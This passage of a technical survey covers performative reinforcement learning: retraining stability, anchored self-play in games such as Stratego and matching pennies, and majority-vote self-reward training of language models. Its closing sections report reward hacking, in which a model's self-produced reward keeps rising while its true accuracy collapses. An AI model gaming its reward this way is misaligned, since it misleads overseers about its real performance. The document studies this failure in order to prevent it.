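The sensitivity assumption makes retraining converge, and Mandal and colleagues also use it to prove that a stable occupancy exists. If the environment can change abruptly, there may be none. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example from supervised learning. A model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction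 alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No prediction is stable, although θ = 1/2 is performatively optimal. Abrupt changes like this are common where people act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo cite data from Wisconsin schools, where pupils' chances of graduating change abruptly at the predicted score below which the school intervenes.

A stable model can be hard to find even when one exists and the response is smooth. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that finding one is PPAD-hard beyond the classic threshold, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of fixed-point problems with no known efficient solution.

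They avoid both obstacles by keeping all the past models and deploying one of them at random. The mixture counts as stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture brings about. They prove that this holds, up to an error that shrinks with time, for the models produced by any *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average loss catches up with that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond. Ordinary gradient descent qualifies if the loss is convex. So does retraining on all past data when the loss is strongly convex. In the example above, retraining on the average of all outcomes so far gives

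0 → 1 → 1/2 → 2/3 → 1/2 → 3/5 → 1/2 → …

which converges to 1/2.

Pooling past data also stops the oscillation in the two-action loop. If each round optimises against the average of all the reward functions observed so far, then at k/β = 4 a policy that starts at 0.90 moves to 0.04, then 0.56, then 0.50, where it stays. In the self-reinforcing version, pooling only delays lock-in. But mixing the two policies of the original cycle does not stabilise it. With k = 1, that mixture earns 0.04 per step, while any single policy would average 0.5 across the same two environments.

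Mandal finds that how well mixtures work in reinforcement learning depends on the transitions. His algorithm, Hedge, updates the policy as a KL penalty to the previous policy would, but with estimated values in place of rewards. If only the rewards respond to the policy, the mixture of all deployed policies approaches stability, however abruptly the rewards change. With two actions per state, γ = 0.9 and a maximum total reward of 10, about 3,500 deployments guarantee that no fixed policy would have earned over 1 more than the mixture on average.

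If the transitions also respond to the policy, only a weaker guarantee, *local* stability, holds without assumptions. Local stability weights each possible improvement by how often the deployed policies visit the relevant state. It can miss gains that come from changing the policy in many states at once. In Mandal's example, a traveller has to survive H stages. At each stage one of two actions is safe and the other is fatal with probability 2ε, and the environment responds by making the policy's less-used action the safe one. Suppose H = 10 and ε = 0.1, and the learner mixes policies that lean very slightly one way or the other, so that each action is safe half the time. With this mixture, the traveller survives about 35 per cent of journeys. Changing the action at one stage gains nothing on average, so the mixture is locally stable. But a traveller who always chose the first action would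 survive every journey in one environment and 11 per cent in the other, or about 55 per cent on average. Mandal proves that in this example no mixture reduces the full, or *global*, gap to zero.

An approximate form of global stability still holds if the transition probabilities always stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed set. The remaining gap is at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³. With ε_P = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 9 out of a possible 10, so the guarantee is weak unless the transitions barely move. A companion result shows that no algorithm with a limited number of trajectories, about 8,300 for a problem with 20 actions, can get the gap below γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), which is about 0.011 here. It doesn't establish whether more data would help.

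Stability is also a weaker property for a mixture of policies than settling, because the individual policies may keep changing and a user interacts with only one of them at a time.

### Environments that respond slowly

Readers and drivers adjust over weeks, while the theory so far lets the environment respond fully before the next retraining. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let each environment depend on the previous one as well as on the current policy. They compare three procedures:

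- Repeated retraining updates the policy after every round.
- Delayed retraining keeps each policy in place for several rounds and then trains on data from the last of them.
- Mixed delayed retraining also waits, but trains on data from all the rounds and gives the recent ones more weight.

In their analysis, waiting reduces the number of retrainings. It also reduces the penalty needed for convergence when the environment reacts weakly to the current policy. Using older data reduces the number of samples needed per round, and it helps most when the environment changes slowly, because the old data are then still nearly accurate.

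They tested the procedures in a version of the same gridworld where the follower's policy moved only part of the way to its new response each round. Each policy stayed in place for three rounds, and the mixed method drew about 30, 33 and 37 per cent of its data from the first, second and third. The mixed method converged fastest whether the follower moved 50 or 15 per cent of the way per round. The researchers measured convergence as distance from the average of each run's own last ten occupancies, after about 12,000 deployments. This measures how quickly a run settles, but not how good its final policy is.

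The two-action example suggests caution about waiting between retrainings. Suppose again that use lowers the reward, with k/β = 4, but that the rewards now depend on a remembered θ, which moves a fraction w of the way to the current θ each round. Near the fixed point, retraining every round multiplies the error in the remembered θ by 1 − 3w.

| Movement per round | Error left after three rounds, retraining every round | Error left after three rounds, retraining once |
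|---|---|---|
| w = 0.15 | 17% | 16%, with the sign reversed |
| w = 0.5 | 13%, with the sign reversed | 163%, with the sign reversed |

When the environment is slow, waiting for it to catch up before each retraining achieves the same progress with a third of the retrainings. Waiting makes a convergent loop diverge when the environment is faster, because the environment's lag was damping the overshoot, as smaller steps did for the news site, and waiting removes that damping. This is consistent with the theorems of Rank and colleagues, which assume a penalty strong enough for the delayed loop to converge. In the self-reinforcing version, a slow environment delays lock-in but doesn't change the threshold.

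### What it costs to aim for the optimum

All these methods seek stability. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that seeks the performatively optimal policy, with an entropy bonus added to the reward. To do so it needs the second part of the derivative, the effect of the policy on the environment, which data from a single policy do not contain. It estimates the whole derivative by experiment:

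1. Choose a random small change to the current policy.
2. Deploy the policy with the change added, let the environment respond, and measure the total reward. Do the same with the change subtracted.
3. Divide the difference between the two totals by twice the size of the change, which gives the slope in that direction.
4. Repeat for many random directions and average the results into an estimated gradient.
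5. In each state, find the action with the largest gradient and move the policy a small fraction of the way towards playing it almost always.

The paper proves that this method reaches a policy within any chosen error of the optimum if the entropy bonus is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. Any policy that the gradient can't improve is then optimal. The rewards and transitions must also change smoothly with the policy, and every policy must visit every state reasonably often. The number of policies to evaluate grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error means evaluating about 16 times as many policies.

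The paper compares the algorithm with repeated retraining in a simulation with five states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and an entropy weight of 0.5. The reward for an action is the probability with which the policy plays it, so the environment is self-reinforcing. Both methods start from the uniform policy, under which every action has a reward of 1/4 and leads to the same mix of next states. Retraining therefore leaves the policy unchanged for the entire run. The uniform policy has a discounted total reward of 5, while a policy that always plays the same action in each state has a total of 20. Starting slightly away from uniform wouldn't have helped retraining, because with these settings each full round roughly halves a small deviation from the uniform policy. The new algorithm left the uniform policy and reached a higher total, with or without the entropy bonus.

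This is a real weakness of retraining, but the test is less favourable to the new algorithm than it looks. The true gradient is zero at the uniform policy, even when it includes the environment's response. The algorithm escapes because its estimate is never exactly zero and its steps have a relative size of 1 per cent, however small the estimate. The test also falls far outside the theorem's condition, in which the entropy bonus contributes at most 2 here and the response of the rewards alone counts for at least 80,000 against it. The algorithm's success therefore doesn't confirm the theory, though it suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

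The simulation used 2,000 altered policies per step, two for each of 1,000 random directions, for a total of 802,000 policies over 401 steps. The experiment took under two hours on a laptop because the program could calculate each environment's response exactly. A news site that needed a day to see how readers responded to each policy would take about 2,200 years.

Small changes to a policy also have small effects, which are hard to detect in noisy measurements. In the one-state example with ε = 0.2, moving from never playing a to playing it 1 per cent of the time raises the average reward from 0.5 to about 0.502. If each reward is 0 or 1, separating those averages by two standard errors takes about half a million observations of each policy. Moving from never playing a to playing it 25 per cent of the time takes only about 3,200 observations of each, but such a large change gives a poor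 estimate of the local slope and may expose users to a worse policy.

Designers can find the optimum with fewer deployments if they know something about the form of the environment's response. In the one-state example, a designer who knew that both rewards changed linearly with θ could deploy two policies, fit a line to each reward, and calculate the optimum. Mandal notes that researchers on performative prediction have found optimal solutions by making parametric assumptions like this. The accuracy of the answer then depends on the assumption, and checking the assumption takes further deployments.

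## Does an anchor help when the reward depends on opponents who also learn?

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against a copy of itself or against a second policy that trains alongside it. The rules stay fixed, but each player's feedback is reflexive because the reward for an action depends on what the opponent does, and the opponent keeps changing in reply.

An anchor, here a KL penalty to a reference policy, can make training against a learning opponent converge in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. With a fixed anchor, training converges to a point slightly away from the equilibrium, and resetting the anchor can remove that error. There are few convergence guarantees outside zero-sum games and some closely related ones.

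A learner that cannot see its opponent's actions may also mistake the opponent for part of the environment. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) tested this with a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the payoffs whenever anyone plays paper. A model that observed both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, but a model that observed only one player's actions became less accurate during training than it had been with random weights.

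### Why self-play goes round in circles

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the column player gets the opposite. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing policy alone. With several learners, it is the counterpart of a performatively stable policy. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads with probability one half.

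Let p be the row player's probability of heads and q the column player's. Heads pays the row player 4q − 2 more than tails, and it pays the column player 2 − 4p more. If the row player starts at 0.6 and the column player at 0.5, the column player shifts towards tails, the row player follows, and the pair (p, q) goes

(0.6, 0.5) → (0.5, 0.4) → (0.4, 0.5) → (0.5, 0.6) → (0.6, 0.5) → …

These are snapshots of a smooth orbit. They assume that both players use *follow the regularised leader*, a family of algorithms that add up each action's past payoffs and choose the policy that maximises this total minus a fixed regulariser. With negative entropy as the regulariser and continuous learning, each player's log-odds of heads change at a rate equal to the payoff gap. The total divergence of the two policies from the equilibrium then changes at the rate

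4(p − ½)(q − ½) − 4(q − ½)(p − ½) = 0,

so the players never get closer to the equilibrium or further from it.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this behaviour is general. In any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result holds for a wide range of regularisers, even if players use different ones, and for networks of players who compete in pairs.

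Follow the regularised leader has no anchor in the sense used here. Its regulariser stays the same size while the payoffs accumulate, so the regulariser has less and less influence on the policy. The same happens with a KL penalty to the previous policy.

The average of all the policies played converges to the equilibrium, but using it means storing old policies or training a network to imitate their average. Learning in separate steps makes the cycling worse. With a step size of 0.1, the divergence from the equilibrium in matching pennies grows by about 1 per cent per step near the centre.

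### A fixed anchor stops the cycling but moves the answer

Now suppose the row player wins 2 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 otherwise. The payoff gaps between heads and tails become 5q − 2 for the row player and 2 − 5p for the column player. Both are zero when each player chooses heads with probability 0.4, and the row player then wins 0.2 per game on average.

With a KL penalty of weight β = 1 to a uniform reference, the fixed point has to satisfy

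ln( p / (1 − p) ) = 5q − 2 and ln( q / (1 − q) ) = 2 − 5p.

The solution is p ≈ 0.49 and q ≈ 0.39. A column player who noticed the row player's error could cut the row player's average winnings from 0.2 to about 0.02 by always playing tails.

The penalty makes the players settle because it pulls each player's log-odds towards the reference, turning the orbit into an inward spiral. Perolat, Munos and colleagues proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) that, in continuous time, the divergence from the new fixed point shrinks at least as fast as e^(−βt) in games like this one. With β = 0.1, the fixed point is much closer to the true equilibrium, at about 0.41 and 0.39, but the guaranteed convergence rate is ten times lower.

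The proof assumes that both players adjust gradually. If each instead jumped to its best penalised reply in every round, as in repeated retraining, β = 1 would be too weak to stabilise the skewed game, because each round would multiply a small distance from the fixed point by about 1.2.

### Moving the anchor to remove the error

Perolat and colleagues remove the error by solving a series of penalised games:

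1. Choose a reference policy for each player that gives every action some chance.
2. Subtract β ln(π/π_ref) for the player's own action from its reward, and add the same quantity for the opponent's action.
3. Let both players learn until they reach the fixed point of this altered game.
4. Make the resulting policies the new references and return to step 2.

The added term in step 2 keeps the game zero-sum. It depends only on the opponent, so it does not affect a player's best choice.

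Starting from uniform references with β = 1, the skewed game gives these fixed points:

| Solutions found | Row player's heads | Column player's heads | Total divergence from equilibrium (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.003 |

After seven solutions, both probabilities round to 0.40. If the reference is at the equilibrium, the procedure stays there because the reference does not pull the policy away.

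A larger β makes each altered game easier to solve but requires more resets. Near the equilibrium of the skewed game, each reset removes about 60 per cent of the remaining divergence at β = 1, but only about 1 per cent at β = 10.

The 2020 paper proves that the sequence converges to a Nash equilibrium if the game is *monotone* and every equilibrium gives every action a nonzero probability. It conjectures that the second condition is unnecessary. Monotone games include two-player zero-sum games, networks of zero-sum games between pairs of players, and games where the effect of each player's policy on its own payoff doesn't depend on what the others do.

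### DeepNash and Stratego

The method became known as *regularised Nash dynamics*, or R-NaD. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) used it in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* to train DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are about 10⁶⁶ possible starting arrangements, too many for the search methods that worked in poker.

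DeepNash learned entirely by self-play, with β = 0.2. It replaced the reference every 10,000 training steps at first and less often later. To avoid a sudden change in the reward, it shifted gradually from the old penalty to the new one over the first half of each interval. It also computed its training estimates with a target network, so it used both main stabilisers.

In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked matches against strong human players on Gravon, an online games site, and won 42 of them. This put it third in both the site's 2022 ranking and its all-time ranking. It also won at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs.

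These results show strong play, but they don't measure how close DeepNash came to an equilibrium, because finding the best possible counter-strategy is computationally infeasible in Stratego. They also don't isolate the effect of the anchor, because the researchers used other methods to prevent mistakes. The network gave every legal move some probability, and patient opponents could wait for a rare blunder, so the researchers added a fine-tuning stage that removed moves with very low probabilities. They also filtered out further obvious mistakes during matches.

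Later work suggests that specialised methods are less necessary than they seemed. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) did more than 7,000 training runs and measured exactly how exploitable the resulting policies were in five large games. Three established families of game-solving methods did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO. But PPO still limits each policy change, and it often includes an entropy bonus, which acts as an anchor.

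Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a real-time strategy game with plain policy-gradient self-play, using only wins and losses as the reward. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The network consistently played better with a running average of its weights than with the latest weights. Averaging would help if the latest policy circled around a better one, but it can also reduce ordinary training noise, and averaging weights is not the same as averaging policies.

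### Magnetic mirror descent

R-NaD has two nested loops, and its convergence proof treats learning as continuous. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, analysed a method with one loop and separate steps. In *magnetic mirror descent*, each player chooses the policy that maximises

Σ π(a) q_t(a) − β KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t),

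where q_t(a) is the current value of action a, ρ is a fixed reference called the magnet, π_t is the current policy and η is the step size. The first penalty limits total drift and the second limits each step.

In games with a single decision, the players converge if η is at most β/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. Each step then divides the divergence from the fixed point by at least 1 + ηβ. In ordinary matching pennies, L is 1, so if β is 0.1, η can be as large as 0.1. With both at 0.1, the divergence shrinks by about 1 per cent per step near the equilibrium, whereas without the magnet it grows by about 1 per cent.

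With a uniform magnet, the fixed point is a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player favours better actions without always choosing the best, as with the pair 0.49 and 0.39 in the skewed game. Sokota and colleagues therefore also tried weakening the penalty over time and letting the magnet trail behind the current policy. Both versions approached the Nash equilibrium in four small games, including two simplified forms of poker. Both did as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker, although an improved version of that method did best. The convergence theorem doesn't cover either version, because it assumes a fixed magnet and penalty.

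In Leduc poker, one of the four games, magnetic mirror descent took fewer than 1,000 iterations to reach a level of exploitability that Perolat and colleagues' earlier method reached after 200,000. With neural networks, it was also harder to exploit than PPO in two larger board games. The comparison with PPO favoured the new method, because the researchers tuned its settings but used default settings for PPO.

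### When answers compete for people's preferences

Zero-sum games also arise in training language models. A reward model usually gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Two policies then play a game in which each tries to produce the preferred answer. At equilibrium, no rival policy's answers are preferred to the equilibrium policy's more than half the time.

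In one of their examples, three groups of people judge answers A, B and C. The first group always prefers B to A, the second always prefers A to C, and the third always prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs. If the groups make up 32, 34 and 34 per cent of the population, a policy that maximises a standard reward model's score always gives A. The equilibrium policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 34, 34 and 32 per cent. If the first group became slightly larger than the others, the reward-maximising policy would switch entirely to B, while the equilibrium policy would barely change.

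Preference models also remove one way that a policy's actions shift its own reward. A reward model scores an answer by how well it did against the other answers in the training data, so refitting the model to a new policy's answers changes the scores. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a preference model learns the same comparisons whichever policy supplied the answers. But the reward for an answer still depends on the opponent's policy.

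The Nash-MD algorithm handles this by changing the opponent. It trains the policy against a mixture of the current policy and the reference, and penalises distance from that mixture. After T steps, the divergence from the equilibrium of the penalised game is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 nats after about 80,000 steps. The bound does not depend on the smallest probability in the reference, which matters for language models because they give most possible answers a tiny probability. As with magnetic mirror descent and a fixed magnet, the solution stays biased towards the reference.

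Munos and colleagues also trained models to summarise text and had a large language model, PaLM 2, judge the results. When the reference had a weight of one eighth in the opponent's mixture, the judge preferred the resulting summaries to those from pure self-play 59 per cent of the time, and to those from a policy trained only against the initial model 84 per cent of the time. But at a weight of one quarter, the advantage over self-play was less than one percentage point. All the runs included a KL penalty to the initial model, so the experiment compared opponents and did not test the anchor itself. The researchers did not tune the methods and presented the experiment as an illustration.

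### Beyond zero-sum games

Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road. If both choose left, each gets 1. If both choose right, each gets 3. Otherwise they get nothing. This game is neither zero-sum nor monotone. If both start by choosing left 90 per cent of the time, right gives an average reward of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and left gives 0.9. With β = 1 and the starting policies as references, learning moves both drivers further towards left, and each reset of the references moves them further still. They end at a Nash equilibrium where each gets 1, although there is another where each would get 3.

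Training settles in this example, but it may not in other general-sum games. As with repeated retraining, a strong enough fixed penalty makes learning converge in any finite game, but this guarantee no longer applies when the anchor is repeatedly reset, because the penalty is then not fixed. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) treats language-model training as a game with more than two players and reports no general guarantee that standard no-regret self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium. One of the paper's results gives a finite-time guarantee but requires storing past policies.

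Even in zero-sum games, the theorems usually assume exact payoffs and a separate probability for every decision. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) relaxes the assumption of exact payoffs by estimating the game from fixed data. Its penalised self-play converges to the equilibrium of the estimated game, so errors in the estimate remain.

Neural networks add errors that the proofs do not cover. In the 2020 experiments on Leduc poker, Perolat and colleagues got their best result by gradually lowering β from 1 to 0.05, but found that training could diverge when β was low. Resetting the reference let them keep β high and still approach the equilibrium.

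*GARIP* (2026) uses a running average of past policies as the anchor instead of periodic resets. The paper proves that this method converges from nearby starting points and conjectures that it converges from any starting point when the anchor is weak. At conventional settings, training collapsed in none of 40 runs with the running average and in 10 of 40 with periodic resets, but collapse rates were similar across the full range of settings. Moving anchors helped only in games where ordinary self-play cycled.

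Learning can also stop cycling without an anchor. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) describes Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, a learning rule from evolutionary game theory that converges to the equilibrium of a zero-sum game without a reference policy. It therefore avoids the error that a fixed reference introduces.

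## What happens when a model supplies its own reward?

A language model can also produce its own reward, without an opponent or an outside judge. Training on maths or coding problems usually requires a reference answer for each problem, which people have to write or check. *Majority-vote training* doesn't need these reference answers. The model samples several answers to a problem, and the training program treats the most common one as correct. Each sampled answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. An early version is test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL (Zuo et al., 2025).

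The policy affects its own reward because an answer earns a reward only if the policy already gives it often. Accuracy tends to rise at first, then fall while the reward keeps rising, at least when the training set is large. Researchers have tried to prevent this with weak KL penalties, which did not work.

### How three votes change a policy

Suppose a problem has two possible answers, A and B, and the policy gives A with probability p. Write z = ln(p/(1 − p)) for the log-odds of A. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies each sampled answer's reward by the rate at which that answer's log probability rises with z, and changes z in proportion to the average. The rate is 1 − p for A and −p for B. Three samples can come out in four ways:

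| Votes | Probability | Change in z | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for A | p³ | 1 − p | p³(1 − p) |
| Two for A, one for B | 3p²(1 − p) | ⅔(1 − p) | 2p²(1 − p)² |
| One for A, two for B | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p | −2p²(1 − p)² |
| Three for B | (1 − p)³ | −p | −p(1 − p)³ |

The split votes cancel on average. The unanimous votes add up to

F = p³(1 − p) − p(1 − p)³ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

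*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives this mean update and calls dz/dt = ηF the *sharpening equation*, where η is the step size. F is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so training pushes the policy towards whichever answer it already prefers. F does not depend on which answer is correct. If A is correct, a policy that starts at p = 0.6 has F = 0.048 and its accuracy on that problem rises towards 100 per cent, while a policy that starts at p = 0.4 has F = −0.048 and its accuracy falls towards zero.

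GRPO has the same mean update multiplied by √2, although it learns from different votes. A unanimous vote gives every answer the same score, so GRPO learns only from split votes.

A strong enough KL penalty to a fixed reference can limit the sharpening. The expected reward for A exceeds that for B by 2p − 1, so this is the self-reinforcing two-action loop with k = 1. If the reference gives A 62 per cent, the policy settles at about 72 per cent with β = 1 and about 99 per cent with β = 0.25. Log-odds of 5 already mean a probability above 99 per cent, but with β = 0.005 the log-odds would have to rise by almost 200 before the penalty balanced the reward.

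*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for problems with any number of answers. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Each round of full optimisation against the current vote multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^(1/β). At β = 1, a majority answer with an initial probability of 40 per cent would rise to 64, 83 and 93 per cent after one, two and three rounds. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes. The policy ends up giving only that answer despite the KL penalty, because the penalty is measured against the current policy rather than a fixed reference.

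### Rise and fall on maths problems

He et al. tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, with about 17,000 maths problems. They used GRPO with eight samples per problem and, by default, no KL penalty. They compared majority-vote training with training on the true answers, and measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers, but accuracy then fell on all three sets while the majority-vote reward kept rising. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the number of updates per batch and the KL penalty, and almost every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

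Shafayat and colleagues (2025) had already reported this kind of failure in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* According to Ding, the model's self-assessed reward kept rising while its true accuracy fell, and in the extreme case it gave the same answer to every problem. Ding does not say whether the team used a KL penalty.

He and colleagues found that a KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more variable. They argue that penalties designed for a fixed reward cannot stabilise a reward that changes with the policy. But the calculation above shows that a penalty this weak would let the policy become nearly certain even if the reward were fixed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about stronger penalties, which would also prevent more of the early improvement.

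The model collapsed sooner with more samples per problem, within 220 steps with 16 samples and within 180 with 32. With eight, it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. More samples make the model's most likely answer more certain to win the vote, whether or not it is correct. Splitting each batch into single-problem updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because most of those updates used samples and votes from an older policy.

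He and colleagues also tested four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own output, which failed in different ways:

- One reward was the probability of the whole answer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, but a hundred give about 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers.
- Two others averaged a measure of uncertainty over the tokens. Repeating a predictable phrase lowers that average, and the model learned to repeat itself.
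- *Self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's predictions for the next token are from uniform, declined about as slowly as majority voting but improved accuracy less.

The same weak KL penalty made little difference with these rewards. Training with the penalty collapsed under every reward except self-certainty, which was already the most stable.

How soon training collapsed also depended on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. In a related 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, more than 80 per cent of rewards stayed correct throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. A test that deliberately sped up the collapse needed no reference answers and less than a fifth as many tokens as that training, so it could be an efficient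 way to choose a model.

To check whether the early gains came from corrected mistakes, the researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the uncertainty rewards. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it had started with.

### Small training sets and test-time training

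Majority-vote training was much more stable when the training set was small. He et al. trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, running each for 600 steps with 32 problems per batch. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable. Runs with 512 or more showed reward hacking, in which the majority-vote reward rose while true accuracy fell. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

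This favours *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. Majority-vote training on 40 problems from a 2023 competition raised accuracy on those problems without collapse. Accuracy also rose on another competition that was not part of the training. Like the subset runs, these runs used no KL penalty by default.

Training also helped when the majority votes were almost all wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems where the model's most common answer was incorrect. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved. In another test, they trained on six problems one at a time, mostly rewarding wrong answers, and the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. They suggest that greater confidence helps on any problem where the model's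 confident answers are correct, even if the model gained that confidence by training on wrong answers to other problems.

The researchers attribute the safety of small sets to local overfitting, in which the model becomes certain about a few problems but otherwise changes little. After 600 steps, its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, which fits their explanation. It also suggests that a cap on KL divergence would be hard to set, since the failed run diverged only about twice as much as the stable one.

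The sharpening equation cannot explain the effect of dataset size, because it treats each problem separately. In 600 steps, the run with 16,384 problems used each one only about once. Its collapse must therefore have come mainly from how training on some problems changed the model's answers to others.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

Ding's explanation is that a network uses some of the same parameters for different problems. Changing an output bias, for example, can make the same answer more likely on every problem. A shared parameter receives the training signal from all the problems, while a parameter that affects only one problem receives a small part of it.

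Ding's model has N problems with two possible answers each. Problem i has log-odds zᵢ = uᵢ + λv, where uᵢ affects only that problem, v is shared by all, and λ is the *coupling*, the strength of the shared effect. Averaged over random batches, the log-odds change at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ²⟨F⟩,

where ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all problems. The first term sharpens each problem separately and gets slower as N grows. The second moves every problem in the same direction and does not slow down.

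Suppose half the problems start with log-odds of 0.5 and the other half with −0.5. Their values of F are 0.058 and −0.058, so the average is zero and the shared parameter does not move. If random noise then adds 0.1 to all the log-odds, F becomes 0.067 for the problems that lean towards A and −0.047 for those that lean towards B. The average is now about 0.01, which moves every problem further towards A.

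A common shift w therefore grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a), where a is the size of each problem's log-odds and F′ is the slope of F. The slope is positive when a is below ln(2 + √3), about 1.32, which corresponds to probabilities between 21 and 79 per cent. At more extreme probabilities, the slope is negative and the shift shrinks.

Whether the model collapses depends on how much the shift grows before the problems become confident. Since a itself rises at the rate ηF(a)/N, dividing one rate by the other gives

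d ln w / da = λ²N F′(a)/F(a).

Adding this up from the initial log-odds a to 1.32 multiplies the shift by e^Λ, with

Λ = λ²N ln[F*/F(a)],

where F* = 0.096 is the value of F at 1.32. If noise starts the shift at size δ, it becomes large enough to change answers when δe^Λ is about 1. The critical number of problems is therefore

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]).

For a coupling of 0.3, noise of 0.01 and initial log-odds of 0.5, the numerator is ln 100 = 4.61 and the denominator is 0.09 × ln(0.0962/0.0576) = 0.0463, so N_c is about 100. Halving the coupling would raise N_c to about 400.

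In Ding's simulations, collapse began at smaller sizes than this choice of δ implies. Fitting the simulations gives Λ ≈ 2.64 at the threshold instead of 4.61, which means about 57 problems for the same case. The closest simulated case, with a coupling of 0.28, had a critical size of 60. In runs that collapsed, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent, because every problem ended with the same answer.

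The simulations supported the formula in other ways. Reducing the coupling from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the critical size from 60 to 5,750, close to the predicted inverse-square relation. Making batches 16 times as large raised the critical size by a factor of only 2.2. When all the problems started with log-odds above 1.32, no answers changed, even with 16,384 problems and up to ten times the usual training in some runs.

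The theory also predicts that larger groups of samples raise the critical size, whereas He and colleagues found that larger groups made collapse happen sooner. These results do not directly conflict, because He and colleagues measured the time to collapse on one dataset, while Ding measured the number of problems at which collapse begins and adjusted the step size to the group size.

### A test in small neural networks

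In a real network, learning to be confident on one problem can also make the network more confident in its existing answers to others. It then becomes confident on those problems sooner, which leaves less time for a common shift to grow. The theory predicts that with enough of this protective sharing, training will not collapse, however many problems it includes.

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct answers, it was right 82 to 92 per cent of the time. Ding then trained it by majority vote with three samples per problem, in 924 runs across 22 combinations of network and settings. Ding describes no KL penalty in these runs or in the simulations.

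One version of the network ran on both the input and a copy with its two halves swapped, then used the difference between the two outputs. Any change that added the same amount to every output cancelled out, which removed the shared push towards one answer. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 runs did when Ding put a strong shared bias back. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes this form of collapse. In the ordinary network, collapse also became more common as the number of problems increased. Under one set of settings, it occurred in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more.

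Predicting which networks would collapse was harder. Ding measured the couplings before training and put them into the formula. In 58 per cent of cases, the formula correctly predicted whether collapse was more likely than not. A full simulation with the same couplings was right in 71 per cent, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 per cent. The simulation ranked the runs well by risk but underestimated how often they collapsed, predicting 46 per cent on average when the actual rate was 71 per cent. For one network, the formula predicted almost no growth of the common shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

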